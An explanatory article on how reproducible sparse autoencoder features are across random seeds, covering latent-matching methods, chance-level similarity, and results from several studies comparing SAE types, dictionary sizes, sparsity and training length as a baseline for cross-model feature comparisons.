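# Seed-to-seed variability of sparse autoencoders as a baseline for comparing features across models

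## What is compared when features are matched between two models?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs because many of the directions correspond to something a person can name, such as text in Korean or the percent sign. Researchers can also use these lists to compare models. If SAEs trained on two models each have a direction for Korean text, that is some evidence that both models learned to represent it. Repeating this comparison over tens of thousands of directions gives a measure of how much the two models have in common.

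SAE training starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same model and the same text learn lists of features that only partly agree. Some of the disagreement between SAEs on different models therefore comes from SAE training rather than from differences between the models. The agreement between separately trained SAEs on one model is the *same-model baseline*, and a cross-model agreement figure means little until it is compared with that baseline.

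### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the architecture of most language models, keeps a vector of $d$ numbers for each token. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, and the running total is the *residual stream*. A token's values in the residual stream, or in any other internal vector such as the output of a feedforward block (MLP), are the model's *activations*. Pythia-160M, a small open model used in much of this research, has $d = 768$.

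Individual neurons are poor units for interpreting activation vectors. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suggest that this happens because of superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction and only a few features are present at a time. They therefore approximated each activation vector as a bias plus a sparse weighted sum of directions, and trained an SAE to find the directions.

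In the general form that Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use, an SAE takes an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ and computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{z}$ has $F$ entries, one for each *latent*. Latent $i$ consists of a row $\mathbf{e}_i$ of the encoder matrix and a column $\mathbf{v}_i$ of the decoder matrix. The encoder takes the dot product of $\mathbf{e}_i$ with $\mathbf{h}$ and adds a bias, and the nonlinearity $\sigma$ then sets most of the $F$ results to zero. If $z_i$ is above zero, the latent fires, and the decoder adds $z_i\mathbf{v}_i$ to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$. The decoder directions together form the *dictionary*, whose size $F$ is normally far larger than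 $d$. Bricken and colleagues used between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. A *feature* is the property of the input that a latent is taken to represent.

Training adjusts both matrices and the biases to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(\mathbf{z}),$$

a reconstruction error plus an optional penalty with weight $\alpha$. SAE designs differ mainly in how they keep $\mathbf{z}$ sparse. The older recipe uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, together with an L1 penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \sum_i |z_i|$. Every active latent then adds to the loss in proportion to its activation, and training tends to silence latents that improve the reconstruction by less than they cost. How many latents fire varies from token to token, and $\alpha$ controls the average only indirectly.

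A TopK SAE needs no such penalty because it keeps the $k$ largest entries of $\mathbf{z}$ and sets the rest to zero. The experimenter therefore chooses the number of active latents in advance; Gerasimov and colleagues mostly used $k = 64$ with $F = 16{,}384$. This selection is discontinuous, since a tiny change in $\mathbf{h}$ can swap one latent for another when the two are nearly tied for last place. Two other common variants are BatchTopK, which applies the cut-off across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent.

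In a ReLU SAE, multiplying a latent's encoder row and bias by a positive number and dividing its decoder direction by the same number leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Without a constraint, training could therefore shrink the L1 penalty merely by rescaling latents. The standard method prevents this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1, so the cosine between two decoder directions is their dot product.

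### Universality and the two kinds of seed

*Universality* is the hypothesis that separately trained models learn the same features, so that what researchers find in one model will hold in others. Researchers often use SAEs to test this because neurons mix features and may have no counterpart in another architecture. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Towards Universality* when they compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

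Any such test involves two random seeds. The *SAE seed* sets an SAE's starting weights and leaves the language model unchanged, so SAEs that differ only in this seed learn from identical activations. In some studies it also sets the order of the SAE's training data. Gerasimov and colleagues kept this order fixed, as did Paulo and Belrose (2026) in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, so the SAEs within each study differ only in initialisation. The *model seed* sets the language model's starting weights and data order. Changing it produces a different model with different activations, which require a new SAE.

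Wang and colleagues describe the sources of variation as nested. A new architecture requires initialising and training a new model, and a new model requires training a new SAE. Comparing two models therefore always involves comparing two SAEs as well. Wang and colleagues estimated how much each level contributes to the variation by comparing SAEs at each level in turn.

### Why latents need matching

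Latent number 500 in one SAE has no particular relation to latent number 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose point out that if we shuffle the rows of a trained SAE's encoder, and reorder its biases and decoder columns in the same way, the resulting SAE computes the same function and contains the same features. Yet an entry-by-entry comparison of the weights would show almost no agreement. An SAE with $F$ latents has $F!$ such versions, and nothing in training favours one over another.

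So the first step in a comparison is to decide which latent in the second dictionary, if any, corresponds to each latent in the first. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) formally define the ideal case in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. Two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ are equivalent if $A' = APD$, where $P$ is a permutation matrix that reorders the columns and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that rescales them. Real pairs of SAEs fall short of this, and the measures below quantify by how much.

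### Matching by direction

The simplest measure gives each latent its nearest neighbour. For latent $i$ in the first dictionary, with decoder direction $\mathbf{v}_i$, compute the cosine with every direction $\mathbf{v}'_j$ in the second and keep the largest:

$$m_i = \max_{j}\ \cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}'_j).$$

Gerasimov and colleagues count latent $i$ as matched if $m_i \geq 0.7$. The *match rate* is the share of latents in the first dictionary that are matched. Other studies use no threshold and report the average of $m_i$ over all latents, called the mean maximum cosine similarity. With either measure, several latents in the first dictionary can have the same closest latent in the second.

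One-to-one matching forbids that. It looks for the permutation $\pi$ that gives the highest total similarity when each latent has a partner of its own:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{F} \cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}'_{\pi(i)}).$$

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds this optimum without trying all $F!$ permutations. Its running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size. For dictionaries of 65,536 latents, Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor for a single comparison. Their score is the average absolute cosine under the best matching, so a direction and its exact opposite count as identical. This fits the mathematical definition of equivalence, but it can overstate the similarity of SAEs whose activations cannot go below zero, because a latent that can only add $\mathbf{v}$ cannot replace one that can only add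 $-\mathbf{v}$. Gerasimov and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose, keep the sign of the cosine.

A toy case shows how nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching can part ways. Let dictionary A have latents for "Monday", "Friday" and legal citations, and let dictionary B have latents for weekday names in general, closing brackets and legal citations. Suppose the cosines between their decoder directions are these:

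| | B1 (weekdays) | B2 (brackets) | B3 (citations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (Monday) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 (Friday) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A3 (citations) | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. All three cosines exceed 0.7, so the match rate is 100%, and the mean maximum cosine is 0.88. One-to-one matching selects the permutation with the highest total cosine from the six possible. This pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.05; giving B1 to A2 instead would lower the total to 1.85. A2, the "Friday" latent, is therefore matched with B2, the bracket latent, at a cosine of 0.20. The match rate falls to 67% and the mean cosine to 0.68.

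Running the nearest-neighbour search from B to A changes the match rate again, to 67%. B1 matches A1 and B3 matches A3, but B2's nearest neighbour is A3, with a similarity of only 0.30. A nearest-neighbour match rate should therefore be reported with its direction. The right answer depends on the question, because dictionary B covers Fridays indirectly but has no latent that means Friday.

On real dictionaries, the choice of matching rule has mattered less than the example suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their analysis with Hungarian matching, and the intersection of the two sets of matched latents, divided by their union, was 0.978. Paulo and Belrose likewise found the share of matched latents essentially unchanged when they replaced Hungarian matching with the maximum cosine. Both checks compared dictionaries of equal size. When the sizes differ, a one-to-one rule must leave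 the surplus latents unmatched, whatever they represent, so the two rules can give different results.

### Adding the encoder, and choosing a threshold

Decoder directions describe what a latent adds to the reconstruction, while the encoder determines when it fires. An SAE's decoder often starts out as a copy of its encoder, transposed, but the two can drift apart during training, and two latents might then write nearly the same direction in response to different inputs. Paulo and Belrose guard against this with a stricter rule. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions, which yields a matching $\pi_{\text{dec}}$, and once on the encoder rows, scaled to length 1, which yields $\pi_{\text{enc}}$. Latent $i$ counts as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner $j$ and both similarities are high enough:

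$$\pi_{\text{dec}}(i) = \pi_{\text{enc}}(i) = j, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}'_j) \geq 0.7, \qquad \cos(\mathbf{e}_i, \mathbf{e}'_j) \geq 0.7.$$

The 0.7 threshold is a convention, and a fairly loose one, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees between the two directions. The distribution of matched cosines supports it. For two SAEs on one MLP of Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found two clusters, with close counterparts at the high end and more or less unrelated pairs at the low end. The average cosine was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. Their examples of matched pairs also fit the threshold. At a cosine of 0.75, automatically generated explanations described both latents as firing on percent signs, while at 0.44 they described one as firing on abbreviations in legal citations and the other on punctuation marks.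 These examples illustrate the threshold but don't test it, because Paulo and Belrose picked them by explanation score, looking for two good explanations above the threshold and for one good and one poor explanation below it.

A match rate is nearly uninterpretable without its threshold. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the cosine threshold, the share of latents that reappeared in nearly all other SAE seeds fell for every SAE design they plotted, but the ranking of the designs did not change. Comparisons made at one threshold therefore seem fairly safe, but a rate at 0.7 in one study cannot be compared directly with a rate at 0.9 in another.

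### Matching by activation

A different approach ignores the weights and looks at when latents fire. Feed the same text to both models, record each latent's activation on every token, and for each latent in the first SAE find the latent in the second whose activations correlate with it most strongly:

$$\rho_i = \max_{j}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(z_i - \mu_i)(z'_j - \mu'_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma'_j}.$$

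Here $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are the two latents' activations on a token, the expectation is over all tokens in the sample, $\mu$ is a latent's mean activation, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma'_j$ are the standard deviations. Wang and colleagues computed this measure for every latent in their Pythia SAEs over one million tokens of web text. Like the nearest-neighbour cosine, the measure is one-directional, and they reported the search from Mamba to Pythia separately.

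Correlating activations requires matching them token by token, so the two models must split text in the same way. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares only pairs of models with a common tokenizer. Correlations are also unreliable for latents that rarely fire. If a latent is active on ten tokens in a million, a couple of coincidences can sharply raise or lower its correlation.

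Correlation also tends to be higher for simple features than for complex ones. Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs by hand and found that those with a correlation near 1 were mostly very simple, firing on one particular word, suffix or punctuation mark. Pairs for more complex features mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.8, even when both latents clearly responded to the same theme, because one fired more strongly on some examples and the other on different ones. A high correlation threshold therefore selects for simple features as well as shared ones.

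Researchers often filter the pairs after matching. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs whose strongest tokens were spaces, punctuation or end-of-text markers, and kept only pairs that shared at least one keyword among their top five tokens. In their main results, they also removed cases where several latents were matched to the same partner. They report that dropping the punctuation-like pairs raised similarity scores significantly. Filtering is a defensible way to remove bad pairings, but it becomes part of the measure, so a baseline computed without the same filters would look artificially low.

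### Why cosine fails between models

Comparing directions within one model is straightforward because both SAEs learned from the same vectors in the same coordinates. Different models have different coordinates, and sometimes their vectors also have different numbers of dimensions. Pythia-70M's vectors have 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M's have 768, so the cosine between a vector from each is undefined.

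Equal length does not help much, for a reason explained in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023). Every part of a transformer that reads from the residual stream or writes to it does so through a matrix. For any invertible matrix $R$, multiplying every writing matrix by $R$ and every reading matrix by $R^{-1}$ leaves the model's outputs the same but changes the vector in the residual stream from $\mathbf{h}$ to $R\mathbf{h}$. (Normalisation layers complicate this slightly.) Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tested this with a random rotation on a model of 200 million parameters, after simplifying its normalisation layers so that they no longer depended on the coordinates. The loss changed by much less than it varies between training runs with different seeds.

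Suppose we put SAEs on the original model and its rotated copy. A latent with direction $\mathbf{v}$ on the original corresponds to one with direction $R\mathbf{v}$ on the copy. The two latents fire on the same tokens and have the same effect on the output, but for a random rotation in hundreds of dimensions, the cosine between $\mathbf{v}$ and $R\mathbf{v}$ is close to zero. Judged by decoder cosine, the models would appear to have no features in common, even though they perform the same computation and the activations of corresponding latents are perfectly correlated.

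Elhage and colleagues found that trained transformers do favour some coordinates, with a few dimensions carrying values far larger than the rest. They provisionally attribute this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. This does little to make the cosine meaningful between two separately initialised models, because nothing in Adam would lead both models to favour the same coordinates. The cosine is more likely to be meaningful between a model and a fine-tuned copy of it, since the copy starts from the original's coordinates and may stay near them.

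Lan and colleagues first pair latents by correlation, then compare the paired decoder matrices using scores that rotation does not change. One such score measures whether latents that lie close together in one dictionary also lie close together in the other. These scores compare the arrangement of the whole set of features, which two models could share even if many individual latents had no good match.

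Researchers usually match individual latents between models by activation correlation. The share of latents that match across two models at a correlation above 0.7 is not comparable to a published same-model rate at a cosine above 0.7, because the two thresholds are not equivalent. Researchers need to compute a new same-model baseline with the same measure, text, threshold and filters as the cross-model comparison, and as far as possible with dictionaries of the same size and SAEs of the same type.

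### The chance level

The similarity between unrelated dictionaries provides a second reference point, lower than the same-model baseline. It is above zero because each latent is matched to the best of many candidates. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is close to normally distributed, with mean zero and variance of about $1/d$. The largest of $F$ such cosines is roughly $\sqrt{2\ln F/d}$, a slight overestimate, which gives about 0.16 for Pythia-160M with $F = 32{,}768$ and $d = 768$. Even the closest of the roughly 500 million pairs in a random set of that size would reach only about 0.23, so almost no matches would pass a threshold of 0.7 by chance. Averages taken without a threshold need to be compared with the chance level. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary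 Learning*, calculated this level for the mean maximum cosine more exactly, to within 0.03% of simulated values for 128 to 1,024 dimensions, and reports a similarity of 0.73 in a small transformer with $d = 128$ as 2.44 times chance. That puts chance at 0.30, nearly double the value for Pythia-160M. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that with limited training, reconstruction looked converged while the similarity of decoder directions across seeds was still within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries. The chance level for activation correlations has no comparably simple formula because it depends on how often the latents fire, so it has to be estimated from a simulation or shuffled data.

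Scoring above chance is a weak test. Lan and colleagues use a version of it when they compare their scores with those for randomly paired latents. A significant result shows that pairing latents by correlation finds similarity beyond chance, but it doesn't show how close that similarity comes to the similarity between two SAEs trained on the same model.

### The two errors

A same-model baseline guards against two errors, which pull in opposite directions.

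Differences between SAE training runs can be mistaken for differences between models. Suppose that 40% of the latents in an SAE trained on model A have a counterpart in an SAE trained on model B. If a second SAE trained on model A with a new seed matches the first at only 42%, then the 60% without a counterpart in model B are little evidence that model A has learned things model B has not. The example is hypothetical, but 42% is the share that Paulo and Belrose found for two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M under their strict matching rule. Wang and colleagues argue that SAE features can be used to compare models only if SAE training adds little randomness of its own, and they want this checked against changes in initialisation, batch size, learning rate, and the amount and order of training data.

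The opposite error is to attribute agreement to the models when the method produced it. For example, two SAEs may end up alike only because they started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise this concern about a study that successfully matched latents between adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using SAEs from the public Gemma Scope collection. They learned from the team behind Gemma Scope that all its SAEs had started from the same seed, and they think the positive results probably depend on that.

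An SAE can apparently score well on the usual benchmarks even when much of its dictionary is set by random initialization. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions that freeze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting weights, or let the decoder move only a limited distance from them. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72. Two SAEs with the same frozen decoder would match perfectly by decoder cosine, whatever activations each was trained on.

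SAEs trained on two different models may agree partly because they started from the same weights. A same-model baseline can reveal this only if its own SAEs have independent seeds. If the cross-model SAEs then agree more closely than the baseline SAEs do, shared starting weights may be inflating the agreement, since two models can hardly have more in common than a model has with itself. Shared starting weights can also contribute to agreement that falls below the baseline, so the SAEs in the cross-model comparison need independent seeds too.

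## How many features do two seeds share on the same activations?

The two largest studies of SAEs that differ only in their random seed report match rates between 30% and 75%. The rate depends on dictionary size, sparsity, training length and the matching rule, and differences in these explain much of the apparent conflict in the literature. The studies agree that some latents appear in nearly every training run and others in almost none, which a single match rate does not show.

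### Two seeds, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They trained each SAE on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the model's own training corpus, in the same order. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their latents under the strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to give a latent the same partner and both cosines to be at least 0.7. The share was 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3.1 8B, which is about fifty times larger than Pythia-160M. The model and the dictionary size both differ between the two results, so their effects can't be separated.

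Many latents remain unmatched even when more seeds are compared. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine, and matched all 36 pairs. For every possible group of two to nine SAEs, they took each member in turn as the base and measured the share of its latents that had no counterpart in any other member. This share fell from nearly 60% with two SAEs to about 35% with nine.

If every latent had the same 42% chance of having a counterpart in each new SAE, only about 1.3% ($0.58^8$) would still lack one after eight comparisons. The observed share is more than twenty times larger, so the failures must be concentrated in particular latents. Paulo and Belrose also found that a curve levelling off above zero fitted the decline in this share much better than one falling to zero. That suggests some latents would remain unique to one SAE however many others were compared, although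 nine seeds are too few to show where the curve ends.

Many of the unmatched latents still have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a short explanation of each latent, then use the explanation to predict which passages would activate it. Latents found in more of the SAEs had better explanations on average, but some latents found in only one SAE also scored well. For example, the explanation of one latent, which fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of 1. This latent's cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the second SAE was 0.10. In a comparison between two models, a latent like this could easily be mistaken for something that only one of the models had learned.

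An earlier blog post from EleutherAI, both researchers' group, gives different numbers for what appears to be the same experiment. It reports that two seeds shared 53% of their latents, and that adding only one more seed lowered the unmatched share from 47% to 35%. As worded, the post's rule doesn't require the encoder and decoder matchings to agree, but this can't explain a gap of 11 percentage points. The post also reports that the 0.7 threshold alone excludes over 99% of the latents on which the matchings disagree. Because the cause of the gap is unclear, differences of about ten points between papers are weak evidence of anything about the models or SAEs.

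### Which settings move the rate

Paulo and Belrose then varied the training settings one at a time on Pythia-160M. Overlap between seeds fell as the dictionary grew and as $k$, the number of latents active on each token, increased. Longer training raised it. The overlap hardly changed across the middle layers, but it was lower in the early layers and the last one.

In GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, SAEs trained on MLP outputs agreed more across seeds than SAEs trained on the residual stream. Pythia did not show this difference.

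The activation function had a clearer effect. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. This held for both ordinary ReLU SAEs and Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly.

### Giving each latent its own reappearance rate

With only two SAEs, a latent either has a counterpart or lacks one. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96, enough to estimate how likely each latent is to come back. They used TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$ on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, and trained each on a billion tokens of web text. One SAE serves as the anchor. For each of its latents, they count how many of the other $N = 95$ SAEs contain a direction within the cosine threshold:

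$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j\ \cos\big(\mathbf{v}_i^{(0)}, \mathbf{v}_j^{(k)}\big) \geq 0.7\Big\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of other SAEs in which latent $i$ reappears, or its *reappearance rate*. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent *stable* if its rate is at least 0.95, which here means it has a counterpart in 91 or more of the 95 SAEs. An *unstable* latent has a rate of at most 0.05, which means it has a counterpart in no more than four.

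The average reappearance rate has a simple relation to the match rate. Averaging $\hat{p}_i$ over all latents means summing the same table of ones and zeros over latents and SAEs, and the order of summation makes no difference:

$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\hat{p}_i \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(\text{match rate from the anchor to SAE } k\big).$$

On average, the anchor shared about 75% of its latents with another SAE. The rates at which individual latents reappeared had two peaks, a large one near 1 and a smaller one near 0. If all latents had been equally likely to reappear, the rates would have clustered around 0.75. However, the latents don't divide cleanly into two groups. In a separate comparison with the same settings, 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% fell between the two cut-offs.

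Several differences could contribute to the gap between this 75% and the 42% on Pythia-160M. Gerasimov and colleagues match features on decoder directions alone, with no condition on the encoder. They study the residual stream of another model, and their dictionaries are half the size, which tends to raise agreement. But their SAEs trained on an eighth as many tokens, which should lower it. No experiment has varied these settings one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributes to the 33-point gap.

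The trends that Paulo and Belrose found also have exceptions. Across three models, three layers and three dictionary sizes, Gerasimov and colleagues found that a larger dictionary did not always increase the unstable share. Going from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The unstable share also varied with depth. With 16,384 latents, it fell from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3% at layer 10, and at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B it was 0.5%. A baseline measured at one layer can therefore be badly wrong for another layer of the same model.

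### Sparsity, reconstruction and the type of SAE

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared five types of SAE on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. Their table includes *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. HierarchicalTopK, a variant of TopK, trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
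|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
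| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

In the TopK rows, each increase in $k$ improves reconstruction and makes the dictionary less reproducible, in line with the earlier result on Pythia-160M. BatchTopK behaves almost exactly like TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that fixing the number of active latents causes most of the instability, whether the SAE applies the limit to each token or across a batch.

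The ReLU SAEs are much more stable but reconstruct less well with a similar number of active latents. Part of their stability advantage remains when they use enough latents to reconstruct about equally well. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents per token explains nearly as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32, and its share of unstable latents is about a ninth as large. JumpReLU gives a better compromise in this setting. At an explained variance of 0.902, it has 3.8% unstable latents, compared with 11.8% for TopK.

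In 2024, before TopK SAEs were common in such comparisons, researchers reported that GPT-2 SAEs with different seeds shared over 90% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to smaller dictionaries and the use of ReLU. Among the papers they cite is *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), which used ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

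Dictionary size is a weaker explanation than it looks. Braun and colleagues' dictionaries began with 46,080 latents, more than the 32,768 in the Pythia experiment. But in the standard SAE they examined most closely, only about 26,000 latents were still alive, meaning they fired at least once on a test sample of 500,000 tokens. An overlap above 90% is hard to reconcile with so many dead latents unless the count excludes them. Braun and colleagues also found that ReLU SAEs were not robust to the seed when trained only to preserve the language model's output, and not to reconstruct its activations. The old figure therefore applies to one training objective as well as one activation function, and it is a poor guide to TopK SAEs.

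### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary does

Training that stops when the reconstruction error levels off may end far too early for matching features across seeds. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, Liu found that the reconstruction error stopped improving by the twentieth pass through the data, while the similarity of TopK decoders across seeds kept rising for over a thousand passes. Liu reports the same pattern in Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters.

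*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training raises decoder agreement from near chance, but that agreement in activations and in effects on the model lags behind. A low match rate between SAEs trained on the same model may therefore mean only that they need more training.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how the match rate depends on the amount of data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the strict encoder-and-decoder rule at 0.7. These are their results for randomly sampled data:

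| Model | SAE type | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

The reconstructions were nearly as good with far less training data. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of the language model's predictive performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. For one BatchTopK configuration on Qwen3-8B, it was 98.4% after 5 million tokens and 98.9% after 500 million. Yet in the matching comparison for the same model and SAE type, only about 1% of latents had a strict match.

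At this stage of training, the number of features counted as shared depends heavily on the similarity threshold. In the Gemma-2-2B BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of latents, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. Many latents may already have been becoming similar to recognisable counterparts without yet being close enough to count as shared.

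There is reason to doubt the 67% figure, because the two SAEs probably started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues list the indices of three matched pairs, and in two of them both latents have the same index. If the starting weights were independent, even one such coincidence would be very unlikely in a dictionary of at least 16,384 latents. One of these two pairs has an average cosine below 0.2, and the explanations of its latents overlap only in mentioning mathematical expressions, so much of the link between the latents may come from the shared starting weights.

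The comparison also differs from a seed baseline because the two SAEs were trained on different amounts of data. Ghosh and colleagues did not match their reference with a second SAE trained on 500 million tokens, so the highest rate one could expect is unknown. Their experiment is better evidence of the effect of training data than of how far two seeds agree.

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their main TopK design from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell quickly at first and then flattened at about 8%. The share of stable latents was still growing at the end, but more and more slowly. Undertraining can therefore explain a very low match rate, but not all of the disagreement between well-trained TopK SAEs.

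### Why another study finds high consistency

Song and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from similar experiments, arguing that high consistency between seeds is achievable. They measure consistency with the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC), the average absolute cosine under the best one-to-one matching, and report values of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs.

PW-MCC averages the cosines of all pairs, including pairs of unrelated latents, so a PW-MCC of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of latents match. Suppose 42% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other 58% had 0.40. At a threshold of 0.7, the match rate would be 42%, while the PW-MCC would be $0.42 \times 0.95 + 0.58 \times 0.40 = 0.63$. The same pair of dictionaries could therefore look less similar in a paper that reports the match rate than in one that reports PW-MCC.

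The choice of measure is only part of the explanation. Song and colleagues also count the matched pairs in each range of cosine similarity for a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, and 13,640 of roughly 16,400 pairs have a similarity above 0.58. The match rate at a threshold of 0.7 therefore can't be above 83%, but it could still be well above 42%.

Song and colleagues' settings favour agreement in several ways. Their dictionary has 16,384 latents, half as many as Paulo and Belrose's, and it reads the residual stream at layer 8 rather than an MLP. They also tried several sparsity levels for each type of SAE and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia-160M this was $k = 20$, the smallest value they tried, and both other studies found that agreement improves as $k$ falls. This best case helps show what an SAE design can achieve, but it is too high a baseline for someone who chose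 $k$ for other reasons. Training length can't explain the higher agreement, since these SAEs saw only 500 million tokens, compared with 8 billion for Paulo and Belrose's.

The studies roughly agree for TopK. The 83% ceiling at $k = 20$ is close to the 75% average that Gerasimov and colleagues found at $k = 64$ with the same number of latents. The lower figure, 42%, comes from a larger dictionary and a stricter rule.

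Song and colleagues' ranking of SAE types is harder to reconcile with other results. On Pythia-160M, they found a PW-MCC of 0.82 for TopK, 0.77 for BatchTopK and 0.74 for Gated SAEs, but 0.49 for JumpReLU and 0.47 for standard ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more reproducible than TopK, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. In the data experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, ReLU SAEs were more reproducible than BatchTopK at every budget on all three models.

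Dead latents are the most likely reason. Song and colleagues report that their standard and JumpReLU SAEs contained more latents that never or rarely fired, and the similarities for the standard SAE peaked at zero. Once a latent stops firing, training does little to align its direction with any in another run, but it still counts as much as any other latent in the average. The ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 can't have had many dead latents with unrelated directions, because those would have been classed as unstable, and only 0.3% to 0.6% of latents were.

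If this explanation is right, the two rankings measure different things. One covers the whole dictionary, including dead latents, and the other covers dictionaries in which nearly every latent is in use. A PW-MCC for live latents only would test the explanation directly, but Song and colleagues did not publish one. Their ranking also varied with the model. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, JumpReLU rose to 0.74, level with BatchTopK, while TopK scored 0.79 and standard ReLU 0.57.

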